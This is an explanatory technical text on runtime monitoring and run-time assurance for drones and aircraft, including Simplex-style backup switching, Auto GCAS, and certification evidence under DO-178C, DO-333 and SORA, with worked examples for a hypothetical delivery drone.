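*Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a later project that used RTLola throughout the development of an aircraft. The researchers worked for three years with Volocopter, a German maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft. One monitor checked a system that chose between sources of flight commands. If the connection to the main controller failed, the system had to switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds. The monitor started a timer when the connection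 failed and reported a violation if the timer ran out before the switch.

During a test flight of the VoloDrone, which can carry up to 200 kilograms, a monitor in the ground station checked that it could always identify the phase of flight from measurements such as rotor speed. The flight showed that the monitor could report to the remote pilot during a real operation, but not how often it would catch a dangerous fault.

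### Detection delay and false alarms

The VoloDrone's sensors report at different times and rates, so the monitor cannot simply compare their latest readings. Once a second, it calculates how often each condition was true during the past second and compares the result with a threshold. This smooths out brief disagreements but delays detection. If the threshold were 80%, a change would take between 0.8 and 1.8 seconds to register.

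Whether such a delay matters depends on the fault. A drone that cuts its motors at 200 feet hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds, so a 1.8-second delay would take up about half of that time. Watchkeeper 006 flew for 57 seconds with its software wrongly in the "on ground" state, so even a monitor several times slower would have left time to abort the landing.

Past-time formulas have a result at every sample. R2U2 also accepts future-time formulas, such as "the drone enters HOLD within one second", but their results may not be available until the deadline. Its latest version reports each result as soon as the data determine it.

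Longer windows can delay warnings by several seconds. One RTLola rule for superARTIS checks once a second whether more than 12 GPS readings in the past five seconds used fewer than nine satellites, and if so, warns that GPS is unreliable. At four readings a second, the thirteenth bad reading arrives three seconds after the first, and the check may come up to a second later. The invented drone would fly 36 to 48 metres in those three to four seconds. At two readings a second, the rule would never give a warning, because five seconds would contain only ten readings. A companion rule covers that case by reporting a violation if fewer than ten GPS updates arrive in three seconds.

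Removing the delay would cause more false alarms. Suppose a monitor raises a false alarm on one sample in a million. At ten samples a second, or 36,000 an hour, a fleet that flies 1,000 hours a day would have 36 false alarms a day. If every alarm made a drone land, the monitor would probably cause more unplanned landings than the fault it was meant to detect.

Averaging doesn't always filter out a single outlying reading. In Copilot's thermostat, one reading of 38 degrees raises the five-reading average from 19.5 to 23.2, past the limit of 21. A single bad reading has the opposite effect on the drone's position monitor, which requires 21 valid readings in a row. One false "not valid" resets the count and blocks the drone's entry to CRUISE for another two seconds.

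Other false alarms come from errors that build up. One of the published superARTIS rules checks that the GPS position is within half a metre of a position calculated from accelerometer readings. That calculation integrates acceleration twice, so a constant acceleration error of *b* grows into a position error of *bt*²/2 after *t* seconds. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared reaches half a metre in ten seconds. Engineers would have to correct the calculated position regularly or compare changes in position over short periods.

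The data can also change on the way to the monitor. Ferguson and colleagues consider messages that are lost, reordered, altered or duplicated, and develop a logic for working out which properties a monitor can still check reliably despite each kind of error. They mention drones whose missing telemetry caused spurious readings, so engineers had to adjust the monitors by hand.

A single lost message can cause an error in the drone's monitor. If the "not valid" sample at 1.0 seconds in the earlier table never arrives, the count runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the drone enters CRUISE at 2.5 seconds without an alarm. A repeated "valid" message could also raise the count too soon. Engineers can prevent both errors by timestamping each message, ignoring repeats and resetting the count after a gap. But every lost message would then delay CRUISE by two seconds, even when the position had been valid throughout.

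### States that the monitor does not receive

A monitor can check only the data it receives. SaFUZZ found that a drone ignored its pilot's attempt to take control early in a takeoff, and the cause was the autopilot's mode. A monitor that received only the application's state could detect the ignored takeover but not identify its cause.

On superARTIS, Baumeister and colleagues connected the monitor to the data logger, which already collected the readings they needed and had spare capacity. The flight software therefore did not have to send extra messages about its internal state, which would have taken time and could have disturbed the controller.

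A monitor in the ground station needs no space on the aircraft and can report directly to the operator, but it loses its data when the radio link fails. It therefore could not check whether the invented drone waited 20 seconds in HOLD and then turned for home, the behaviour that matters most during a lost link.

Some facts, such as the aircraft's true position, are not available anywhere on board. The drone's monitor relies on the autopilot's validity check for position, so it would miss a position that was wrong but looked normal. When Baumeister and colleagues tested a GPS receiver by pushing an aircraft around an enclosed yard by hand, the receiver's speed readings were wrong by up to 1.5 metres per second, mainly because the walls reflected the satellite signals. They also suggest poor position estimates as one reason superARTIS appeared to cross its geofence several times on one mission.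 A monitor that uses the same position estimate as the autopilot could raise false alarms about the fence or miss a real crossing.

Volocopter's method of working out the flight phase from measurements gives some protection. If the software is in its "landed" state while height and rotor speed indicate flight, the state, the measurements or both are wrong. As with touchdown sensors, the comparison works best when the monitor and the mode logic use different measurements.

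### Checking the right property

Scott and colleagues distinguish between checking that a monitor's code matches its specification (*verifying* it) and checking that the specification expresses what people wanted (*validating* it). CopilotVerifier deals only with verification.

A monitor whose code has been proved correct can still miss a fault if it checks the wrong rule. On Watchkeeper 006, such a monitor for the rule "register a landing only when the touchdown guard is true" would have raised no alarm, because the guard's conditions were all met while the aircraft was in the air. A monitor for the rule "never be in the 'on ground' state when GPS or barometric height is more than 10 metres above the runway" would have raised one, without needing a stronger proof of its code.

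The invented drone's rule has two gaps. It applies only to CRUISE, although RETURN also needs a valid position. It also requires two seconds of valid readings, but the example does not show that this is long enough for the position estimate to settle. An engineer would have to measure the settling time on the real receiver.

Engineers can look for such gaps by running the monitor on recorded flights. Engineers at Volocopter first ran it on logs known to satisfy or violate each rule, then tested it with a simulated aircraft, then with the real flight computer on the ground, and finally in flight. After the first stage, they kept the rules unchanged and adapted only the software that fed data to the monitor, because changing a rule would have meant checking it again. R2U2's web-based playground lets engineers step forwards and backwards through a recording and see when each formula becomes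 true or false.

Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021), in *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System*, applied R2U2 to recorded data from a rocket that had an accident involving its aerobraking control system. They found that the monitor would have prevented the accident. This is good evidence that the monitor would catch that fault, but they wrote its rules knowing about the accident. A harder test would use recordings of faults that the rule writers had not seen, such as the failed runs that SaFUZZ collects.

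## Handing control to a trusted backup

An alarm makes a flight safer only if someone or something acts on it. When the radio link has failed, the operator cannot intervene, so the aircraft has to respond by itself. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor switches control from a function that nobody has proved safe to a simpler one that engineers trust. On the invented drone, the unproven function could be a neural network that steers around obstacles in CRUISE, and the trusted one could be a short program that brakes and hovers.

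### The parts of the architecture

*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) described an early version of this approach, called Simplex, in which a simple, trusted controller stands by to take over from a higher-performing but unverified one. Simplex let engineers upgrade control software while the system was running, and the paper demonstrated it on a process for making semiconductors. *ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the idea from Simplex to a 2001 aerospace paper and a 2013 US Air Force study, which called it run-time assurance.

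The standards body ASTM published a standard for the method, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current edition, F3269-21, divides the system into these parts:

| Part | What it does | On the invented drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the job, without proof that it is safe | Neural network that steers in CRUISE |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on what it has validated | Compares position readings from several sensors |
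| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and selects who controls | Compares the distance to the geofence with the stopping distance |
| Switch | Passes on one function's commands | Sends the motors commands from the network or the backup |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Brakes and hovers |

Every part except the complex function needs evidence that it works. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, that evidence must meet the assurance level the complex function would have needed on its own. For example, if a steering error could kill someone, the backup program that brakes and hovers must be as trustworthy as a fully proven steering program.

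The standard also distinguishes a *predefined bound*, such as the fence, from a *trigger threshold*, the earlier point at which the monitor acts. Crossing the threshold is a normal event, but crossing the bound means the run-time assurance has failed.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) marks the changes from the 2017 edition, which covered the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft. The revised edition, catalogued as ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), can apply to part of an aircraft and to some crewed aircraft, and it allows a person to serve as the complex function or recovery function. It is also meant to let developers update the complex function after approval with few changes to the approval itself. New examples include an autopilot that keeps learning in flight.

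The most useful addition for mode logic is *coverage*. Wherever the complex function will operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the developers must supply it or forbid operation there. The invented drone's backup needs a good position estimate to hover, so the network must not be allowed to steer between tall buildings that block GPS unless the drone has another way to measure its position.

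### When the switch must act

A drone flying at 20 metres per second towards a fence 10 metres away has not broken any rule yet, but it cannot stop in time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a rule now from the smaller set, *S*, from which the aircraft can keep satisfying it. *S* depends on the recovery function, because a drone that brakes harder can safely fly closer to the fence.

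Let *x* be the aircraft's present state, including its position and speed. Let *R*(*x*, Δ) be every state it could reach in the next Δ seconds, whatever the complex function commands, where Δ is the time until the next check can take effect. The complex function may keep control only if

*R*(*x*, Δ) ⊆ *S*

The recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe from every reachable state. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework for robots built around this kind of requirement and tests it in simulation and on a real drone. The framework's decision module checks the drone at fixed intervals and switches to the recovery function if the drone could break the safety rule before the next check.

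Suppose a faster version of the invented drone flies straight at its fence at *v* = 20 metres per second. It can brake at *a* = 4 metres per second squared, and *t* = 0.5 seconds pass between a measurement and the start of braking. The switch must act at a distance of at least

*D* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 4) = 10 + 50 = 60 metres

The half-second has to include the age of the sensor reading, the interval between checks, the monitor's calculation and the time the motors take to respond. Small changes in these assumptions move the threshold a long way:

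| Change | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 60 m |
| The position reading arrives another 0.5 s late | 70 m |
| The network accelerates at 4 m/s² until braking starts | 71 m |
| A tailwind raises the ground speed to 25 m/s | 91 m |
| The same tailwind also cuts braking to 3 m/s² | 117 m |
| The drone has already slowed to 10 m/s | 17.5 m |

If the reading is late and the threshold stays at 60 metres, the drone is 50 metres from the fence when the switch acts and 40 metres away when braking starts. It crosses the fence at about 9 metres per second and stops 10 metres outside. A tailwind is worse because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The 60-metre threshold is also correct only if the network cannot make the drone fly faster than 20 metres per second, since *R* includes everything the network might do.

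For a more complicated aircraft, engineers may have no formula for *S*. The monitor can then repeatedly simulate the recovery manoeuvre from the current state during flight, and switch when the simulated path comes too close to a bound. Hobbs and colleagues point out that longer predictions are less accurate. The simulated path must also end in a manoeuvre the aircraft can sustain, such as a circle for an aeroplane or a hover for a multicopter, though a hover is safe only while the battery lasts.

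Checking each path before using it can also make an unproven backup acceptable. If the backup fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one that passed the check. The program that checks the paths still has to be correct.

More cautious switching leaves an aircraft less room to fly. In *SOTER on ROS* (2020), a drone whose monitor looked further ahead along its planned route had to stay further from the walls. If engineers could guarantee only 2 metres per second squared of braking, the hypothetical drone would need 110 metres instead of 60. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues try to recover some of that room for ground robots by choosing among several trusted backups as conditions change.

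### Checking the switch and its way back

The switch chooses between functions, so it is itself a small state machine. A first draft for the invented drone might look like this, where *d* is the measured distance to the fence and *D* is the distance needed at the present speed:

| State of the switch | Condition | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| NETWORK | *d* > *D* | NETWORK |
| NETWORK | *d* ≤ *D* | BRAKE |
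| NETWORK | position lost | LAND |
| BRAKE | *d* > 30 m for 5 s | NETWORK |
| BRAKE | *d* ≤ 30 m, or *d* > 30 m for less than 5 s | BRAKE |
| LAND | always | LAND |

The draft fails the determinism check because the software may still hold an old value of *d* after the position is lost, so the row for a lost position overlaps with one of the two rows above it. The draft also omits the case where the position is lost in BRAKE and the drone can no longer hover in place. Both faults disappear if "position lost" leads to LAND from either state and the other rows apply only while the position is valid.

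A third fault appears only over several steps. If the switch acts at 60 metres and everything goes as calculated, the drone stops right at the fence. The braking program never moves the drone away from the fence, so *d* never exceeds 30 metres and the network never regains control. The drone hovers until its battery runs low. A model checker would find this fault if the model included the drone's distance from the fence. Desai and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring the safe controller to bring the drone into a "safer" region, from which the system can return control. The invented drone's backup should likewise fly the drone back from the fence after stopping it.

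Without the 30-metre condition, control could switch repeatedly between the network and the backup. Suppose the switch returned control to the network as soon as *d* was greater than *D*, and braking began after 0.3 seconds instead of the 0.5 allowed for. The network would regain control with the drone 12 metres from the fence and still approaching it at 8 metres per second. The network could then speed up and trigger the switch again, so the drone would approach the fence in jerks. Hobbs and colleagues call this *chatter* and warn that it can wear out actuators. Hysteresis or a latch prevents it, as in other mode logic.

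The network also needs to be reset when it regains control, or it may steer towards an old target, as the drone in the SaFUZZ tests did. If the network's next waypoint is still outside the fence, even a well-designed switch will send the drone back and forth between the fence and the safer region.

In ASTM's 2017 text, repeated recoveries during one mission are a possible sign that the complex function is not working properly. The text also distinguishes temporary recoveries, which return control to the complex function, from terminal ones, in which the backup keeps control until the flight ends. The designers of the hypothetical drone could combine the two types by having it land after the third recovery. The switch would then need a counter, which would add states that have to be checked.

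### When monitors call for different recoveries

An aircraft may have separate monitors for the fence, the ground and other traffic. Under the revised F3269, the safety monitor has to turn their recommendations into a single choice, and the designer has to state the order of priority, which the standard does not prescribe. The 2017 text advises designers to consider the aircraft's state, the outcome of each recovery and how long each one takes.

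One approach is to deal with the most critical danger first. Hobbs and colleagues describe a NASA design that does this. In their example, an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, and the system might cross the fence to avoid the ground. That is often the right choice, but it breaks a limit that the fence monitor was there to enforce.

The underlying difficulty is that an aircraft can be in the safe set for each of two dangers even when no single manoeuvre avoids both. Suppose an uncrewed aeroplane is flying towards a fence with a hill to one side. Turning away from the fence would fly it into the hill, and climbing straight ahead would clear the hill but cross the fence. If a separate monitor checks for each danger, neither triggers the switch to the backup, because a manoeuvre that avoids its own danger is still available. The switch has to happen earlier, while one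 manoeuvre can still avoid both.

An integrated system can test each manoeuvre against every bound. The US Air Force's Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, for example, rejects a manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues say integration gives better solutions but adds greatly to cost and development time. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but more then depends on the selection logic being correct.

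### Fighters that pull up by themselves

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), used on crewed fighters, has the best record in service. The pilot fills the role of the complex function. The system compares a predicted recovery path with a digital terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

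In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure during the test programme, which ended in 2010. If those recoveries were independent and resembled real emergencies, engineers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 560 recoveries would fail.

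The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system does not engage during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a system it relies on has failed. Without that last condition, a faulty navigation unit could cause Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

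To avoid interfering with the pilot, the backup has to wait longer than a cautious designer might like. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they became uncomfortable waiting any longer. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

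This is strong evidence that a simple monitor and recovery can work for years in demanding aircraft, but weaker evidence that they would work with unproven software, because a trained fighter pilot seldom needs rescuing.

### NASA's automated risk mitigation

*Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes the design and early tests of a system NASA built for small drones to monitor several dangers at once. The system runs separately from a commercial autopilot and can order the autopilot to change mode. Bench tests of its risk assessment covered 92 cases. The first round exposed a design error, which the team corrected before repeating the tests.

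Each danger leads to a recommended action, and the system chooses the action with the highest priority:

| Danger | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation lost or battery low | Land immediately | 1 |
| Control link lost | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Obstacle within 50 feet | Hover | 3 |
| Risk of falling on people | Land immediately or at the assigned place, depending on the risk | 1 or 2 |

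Another monitor, built with NASA's Copilot language, checks that the autopilot can carry out the chosen action. It always permits an immediate landing, but permits a hover only if navigation is healthy. Returning to the flight plan also requires valid waypoints and the pilot's permission, given through the throttle setting.

*Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports the flight tests, which used an eight-rotor drone. In 61 flights, the system only recorded what it would have done, and in 54 more it controlled the autopilot's mode. The buildings and crowds were virtual, so a mistake would not hurt anyone. The autopilot responded almost immediately and as expected in nearly all cases.

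On one flight, the system ordered a hover near each of two buildings, and each time the pilot flew the drone past the building before handing control back. Later, the drone approached a dense virtual crowd in a high simulated wind while close to a building. The system correctly prioritized the assigned landing place over a hover. Further on, in a narrow gap between two buildings, the risk to the crowd rose and the system ordered an immediate landing. The pilot took over within seconds.

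The last response shows the weakness of a fixed priority order. Landing at once makes sense if the drone is likely to fall out of control, but a controlled landing in a crowd is also dangerous, and the published priority rules do not include a check that the ground directly below is clear. The flights verified that the system followed its rules, but because the crowd was virtual, they could not show whether those rules would reduce injuries.

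On another flight, a weak telemetry signal set off the autopilot's own failsafe before the new system reacted to a nearby building. Two independent sets of mode logic could therefore change the drone's mode. Ancel and colleagues have since begun to study how such systems should coordinate, starting with a system that avoids other aircraft.

They also acknowledge that the tests fell short of full run-time assurance. The commercial autopilot carried out every recovery, so the backup relied on the same unproven software that the system was meant to guard against. A complete version would have an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot failed.

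### Shield AI's account of its own project

Shield AI, an American defence company, is developing a system with several monitors for Hivemind, its AI software for flying uncrewed aircraft. *Resilient Shield* (Logan, 2025) gives the company's own account of three tests. In one, in June 2025, a ground-collision monitor on a Cessna 170 issued "Pull Up" alerts for simulated terrain. In another, in August, the monitor intervened when Hivemind steered a small remote-controlled aircraft towards a simulated hazard.

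The November test combined ground and traffic monitors on a Bearhawk 5 aircraft. In one scenario, with traffic on its right and terrain to avoid, the aircraft turned left and climbed. Separate recoveries for traffic and terrain can fail in this kind of conflict. Logan doesn't report the number of attempts, missed dangers or false alarms, so the account shows that the system can work but not how reliably. The company planned to offer the system to customers by mid-2026.

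### Can a monitor make an unproven function safe?

Supporters of run-time assurance argue that a learned function can fly without being proven safe if a proven monitor and recovery function bound what it does. This is attractive because the proof does not grow with the learned function. A neural network with a billion parameters needs the same geofence monitor as one with a thousand, and engineers can retrain either without proving the monitor again. The backup also does not have to match the network's abilities. A program that can only brake and hover is enough to stop a delivery drone from leaving its airspace.

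*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a test of this argument at Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker. A neural network used camera images to find the centre line while an aircraft taxied. The team deliberately trained it badly, for example by using only morning images before testing it in the afternoon. The network steered unsafely on its own, but when several monitors were added, the system slowed or stopped the aircraft before it left the pavement.

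Cofer also asks whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the learned function. They can for a geofence, because the monitor needs only position, speed and a formula, but it would not stop the drone from lowering a parcel onto someone inside the fence. This is much harder if the network decides whether a garden is clear of people before the drone lands. The monitor must then detect people too, which may be as difficult as the network's own task. The argument therefore works best for dangers that simple measurements can reveal.

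The number of rescues matters too. Suppose the complex function creates a dangerous situation *λ* times an hour, and run-time assurance fails to resolve a fraction *p* of them. The accident rate is

*λp*

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. If a drone's system did equally well, *p* would be 1 in 50. A network that needed rescuing once in 1,000 hours would then crash once in 50,000 hours, but one that needed rescuing every hour would crash once in 50 hours. Hobbs and colleagues warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. The claim therefore holds only if the unproven function is already fairly good and rarely needs its backup.

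### Shared sensors, missing recoveries and needless switches

Even a proven monitor can miss a fence crossing if it uses the same faulty position estimate as the network. If the error never exceeds 15 metres, engineers can allow for it by raising the threshold from 60 to 75 metres. Catching a larger error requires comparing different kinds of measurement.

Cofer's demonstration estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, inertial sensors and a conventional program that detected the painted line. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) similarly recommends using different algorithms or sensors, because identical copies can fail together. Two different algorithms can still fail together if they rely on the same camera and its lens is dirty, just as a second altimeter did not help Watchkeeper in cloud.

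Sometimes the monitor correctly detects danger but no recovery works. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical damage can change how a vehicle moves, so a backup designed for the undamaged vehicle may fail. If a motor fault halves the hypothetical drone's braking, and the switch to the backup happens 60 metres from the fence, the drone crosses the fence at 14 metres per second. *RSimplex* proposes a control architecture designed to tolerate both software and physical failures. Designers can also monitor the motors and enlarge the margin when one weakens, or forbid flight where the damaged aircraft could not recover.

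The last resort is a recovery that needs no working motors. NASA's geofence monitor, Safeguard, continuously predicts where the drone would hit the ground if it lost all power. Ignoring air resistance, a drone that cuts its motors at 60 metres up and 20 metres per second travels another 70 metres before impact. With the half-second delay, the monitor would have to trigger the cut 80 metres from the fence. Cutting the motors keeps the aircraft inside its boundary even if its controls have failed, but it is acceptable only where nobody is underneath. Germany's aerospace centre studied a cargo drone that would end its flight at a geofence, on routes over unpopulated land.

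Making the monitor more sensitive reduces the dangers it misses, but a needless switch can itself cause a crash, as ArduPilot's abandoned landing did in the Avis tests. If needless switches occur *μ* times an hour, and a fraction *h* of them end in a crash, the total accident rate becomes

*λp* + *μh*

Suppose the backup needs to take over from the network once in 1,000 hours, and 1 in 50 of these takeovers fails and causes a crash. Needless switches to the backup occur once in 100 hours, and 1 in 1,000 of them causes a crash. The total is 3 crashes in 100,000 hours. If a more sensitive monitor halved the failed takeovers but made needless switches ten times as common, the total would rise to 11 crashes in 100,000 hours.

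A milder first response reduces this drawback. The taxiing system could order the aircraft to slow down before ordering it to stop. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway, where a stationary aircraft would block the next landing. For the invented drone, slowing from 20 to 10 metres per second near the fence cuts the distance it needs to stop from 60 metres to 17.5, so the network can often keep control.

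## Evidence that regulators accept

A regulator has to decide whether the proofs, tests, monitors and backups provide enough evidence before the hypothetical drone can carry parcels over other people's houses. For airliner software, regulators examine how engineers specified, wrote and checked the code. For a small drone, they may accept a long record of flying without a failure. European authorities first assess how much harm a crash could do, then ask for stronger evidence where the potential harm is greater.

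### Software levels and traceability

DO-178C is the standard for software on certified civil aircraft. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes compliance with it as the primary means of getting such software approved. The standard leaves the method of development largely to the developers and lists objectives, each of which needs evidence. The number of objectives depends on the worst effect that a software fault could have:

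| Level | Worst effect of a fault | Objectives | Code coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

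Even at level D, engineers must test every high-level requirement, but they need not measure which code the tests ran. At level A, someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives.

For large airliners, regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can calculate such figures for hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software, even at Level A. It relies on careful development and checking to leave few serious faults.

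*Traceability* means that engineers can follow each requirement down to the code and tests, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. For the invented drone, with a switch added to its lidar, part of the chain might be:

```
Aircraft requirement   The motors shall not stop in flight.
        |
High-level requirement In LAND, the software shall stop the
        |              motors only after touchdown.
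Low-level requirement  Stop the motors if the lidar reads less
        |              than 0.3 m and the switch is closed.
Source code            The function that evaluates the guard
        |
Tests                  0.29, 0.30 and 0.31 m, with the switch
                       open and closed
```

Following the chain downwards reveals any requirement that nobody has implemented or tested, and following it upwards reveals any code that traces to no requirement. The figure of 0.3 metres has no source higher up, because the designers chose it themselves. DO-178C calls such a detail a *derived requirement*, and developers must pass it to the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft. This procedure should alert those assessors to details like Watchkeeper's rule that a touchdown could count from 20 metres during master override, but they would still have to recognise the danger.

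DO-178C cannot ensure that the system requirements it starts from are right. *From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) explains that engineers allocate system requirements to the software, where they become its high-level requirements. Engineers choose the system requirements under a separate process, so complying with DO-178C would not by itself correct a touchdown rule like Watchkeeper's.

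Developers can propose an alternative to DO-178C. In 2021, a task force of industry and the European and American aviation regulators, EASA and the FAA, produced 20 criteria for judging such alternatives. Each criterion describes one intent behind the existing rules, so a company can try to meet that intent in another way.

### Models and proofs under DO-331 and DO-333

Two supplements adapt DO-178C to the methods that engineers use most on mode logic. DO-331, which covers models, distinguishes a *specification model*, which defines what the software should do, from a *design model*, which defines how it does it. One model can't fill both roles. If the invented drone's developers generate code from its transition table, the table is a design model, and they need separate requirements to check it against. Separate requirements are useful because comparing the table with itself would never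 reveal that "link restored" is missing.

DO-333 covers formal methods, which combine a mathematically defined model with an analysis of it. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) notes that DO-333 emphasizes *sound* methods, which never report that a property holds when it might not. Naydich and Nowakowski's partial search with Spin in 1998 was good at finding errors, but it could skip states, so it would not count as a sound proof. Developers must also state and justify the assumptions behind each analysis.

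NASA commissioned Boeing and Rockwell Collins in 2012 to show how formal methods could be used in practice. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a flight guidance system with two channels. Abstract interpretation calculates a range that contains every value a variable could take. The studies concentrate on the evidence needed for DO-178C's verification objectives, and Cofer and Miller state that the studies do not represent a complete certification effort.

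For the invented drone, proofs could supply evidence for some objectives and not others:

| What the developers must show | What a proof about the mode logic contributes |
|---|---|
| The high-level requirements are consistent | Finds conflicts, such as two next states for one event |
| The design meets those requirements | Checks every reachable state of the design model |
| The source code matches the design | Counts only if the analysis covers the code too |
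| The compiled program meets the requirements | Counts only if the developers show that compiling preserved the property |
| The program works on the aircraft's computer | Little: engineers still need tests on the hardware |

*From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* lists the item in the second row as a use for the model checker in the commercial tool Simulink Design Verifier. NASA's CopilotVerifier checked the C code of a monitor but left the gap described in the fourth row, because the proof relied on the Clang compiler.

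A proof can replace some tests, which leaves less for a coverage figure to measure. DO-333 instead requires evidence that the proofs cover each requirement fully, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the code contains no unintended data flows or unneeded parts. The completeness of the requirements is the hardest of these to establish, as Butler and colleagues found with their flight guidance system.

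Regulators also have to trust the tools. A faulty code generator can introduce an error into the aircraft's software, whereas a faulty model checker or test program can only fail to detect one, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains for verification tools in general. According to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*, developers generally need to qualify any tool whose output they use as certification evidence, which means showing that the tool is dependable. Formal methods tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA funded a study from 2014 to 2016 of whether it was feasible.

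### Approval by demonstrated flying

Many small drones use an open-source autopilot whose developers did not follow DO-178C, and producing the missing evidence afterwards could cost more than the rest of the project. The FAA therefore accepts flight testing as evidence for low-risk drones. The manufacturer must fly the aircraft for a set number of hours, across the weights, winds and temperatures it wants approved, without a crash, a loss of control or a departure from the permitted area. ASTM F3478 describes how to plan such a programme. Matternet's M2 delivery drone received an FAA type certificate this way in 2022.

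The number of hours determines what the flights can show. If failures occur at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

e^(−*λT*)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

*λ* = ln 20 / *T* ≈ 3/*T*

To show a rate below one per million hours, the manufacturer needs three million hours without a failure. The table gives the time this would take with ten drones that each fly eight hours a day:

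| Rate to be shown | Failure-free hours | Time with ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 hours | 150 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 10 years |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 103 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 103,000 years |

One failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so a test programme to show a rate of one failure in a million hours grows from 3 million to 4.7 million hours. Manufacturers also need a drone that fails much less often than the rate they are trying to show. A drone that fails once in 1,000 hours has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 28,500 hours.

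Flight tests use real weather, real sensors and the real compiler, so they can expose faults that a proof misses because nobody thought to model them. But they expose a fault only if the conditions that trigger it occur. If it rains during 1% of a 3,000-hour programme, the drone flies 30 hours in rain. The upper bound on the failure rate in rain is then one in ten hours, even though the overall bound is one in 1,000, so a lidar that misreads in rain could easily pass.

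Mode logic has the same difficulty with rare events. A drone might fly for months before its link fails while its battery is low. Engineers can cause these events deliberately and count attempts instead of hours. If the drone responds correctly to 300 forced link failures in a row, they can be 95% confident that it gets fewer than about 1 in 100 wrong, provided that the forced failures resemble real ones. At five minutes each, 300 attempts take only 25 hours.

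### Europe's risk-based process

JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which begins with the flight an operator wants to make. European authorities use it for drones that are too risky for the simplest rules but do not need full certification for every flight.

The operator first finds a ground-risk number from the drone's size, its speed and how many people live below the route. Measures such as a parachute can reduce this number. The operator then assesses the risk of meeting other aircraft, and the two risks together determine a level from I to VI. Higher levels have stricter requirements for design, operator procedures and training, and more outside checking of the evidence. At the lowest levels, a declaration is often enough. At level IV, EASA examines the design, and levels V and VI require certification.

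Suppose the invented drone is 1.5 metres across and flies at 12 metres per second, and that its air risk is in the second-lowest of four classes. A parachute with strong evidence behind it lowers the ground-risk number by two:

| Route | Ground risk | Level without parachute | Level with parachute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland, 20 people per square kilometre | 4 | III | II |
| Suburb, 1,000 people per square kilometre | 6 | V | III |

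The same mode logic can need much more evidence for flight over a suburb than over farmland. Under DO-178C, however, the software level depends on how badly a fault could harm the aircraft and the people it endangers, and it normally stays the same wherever the aircraft flies.

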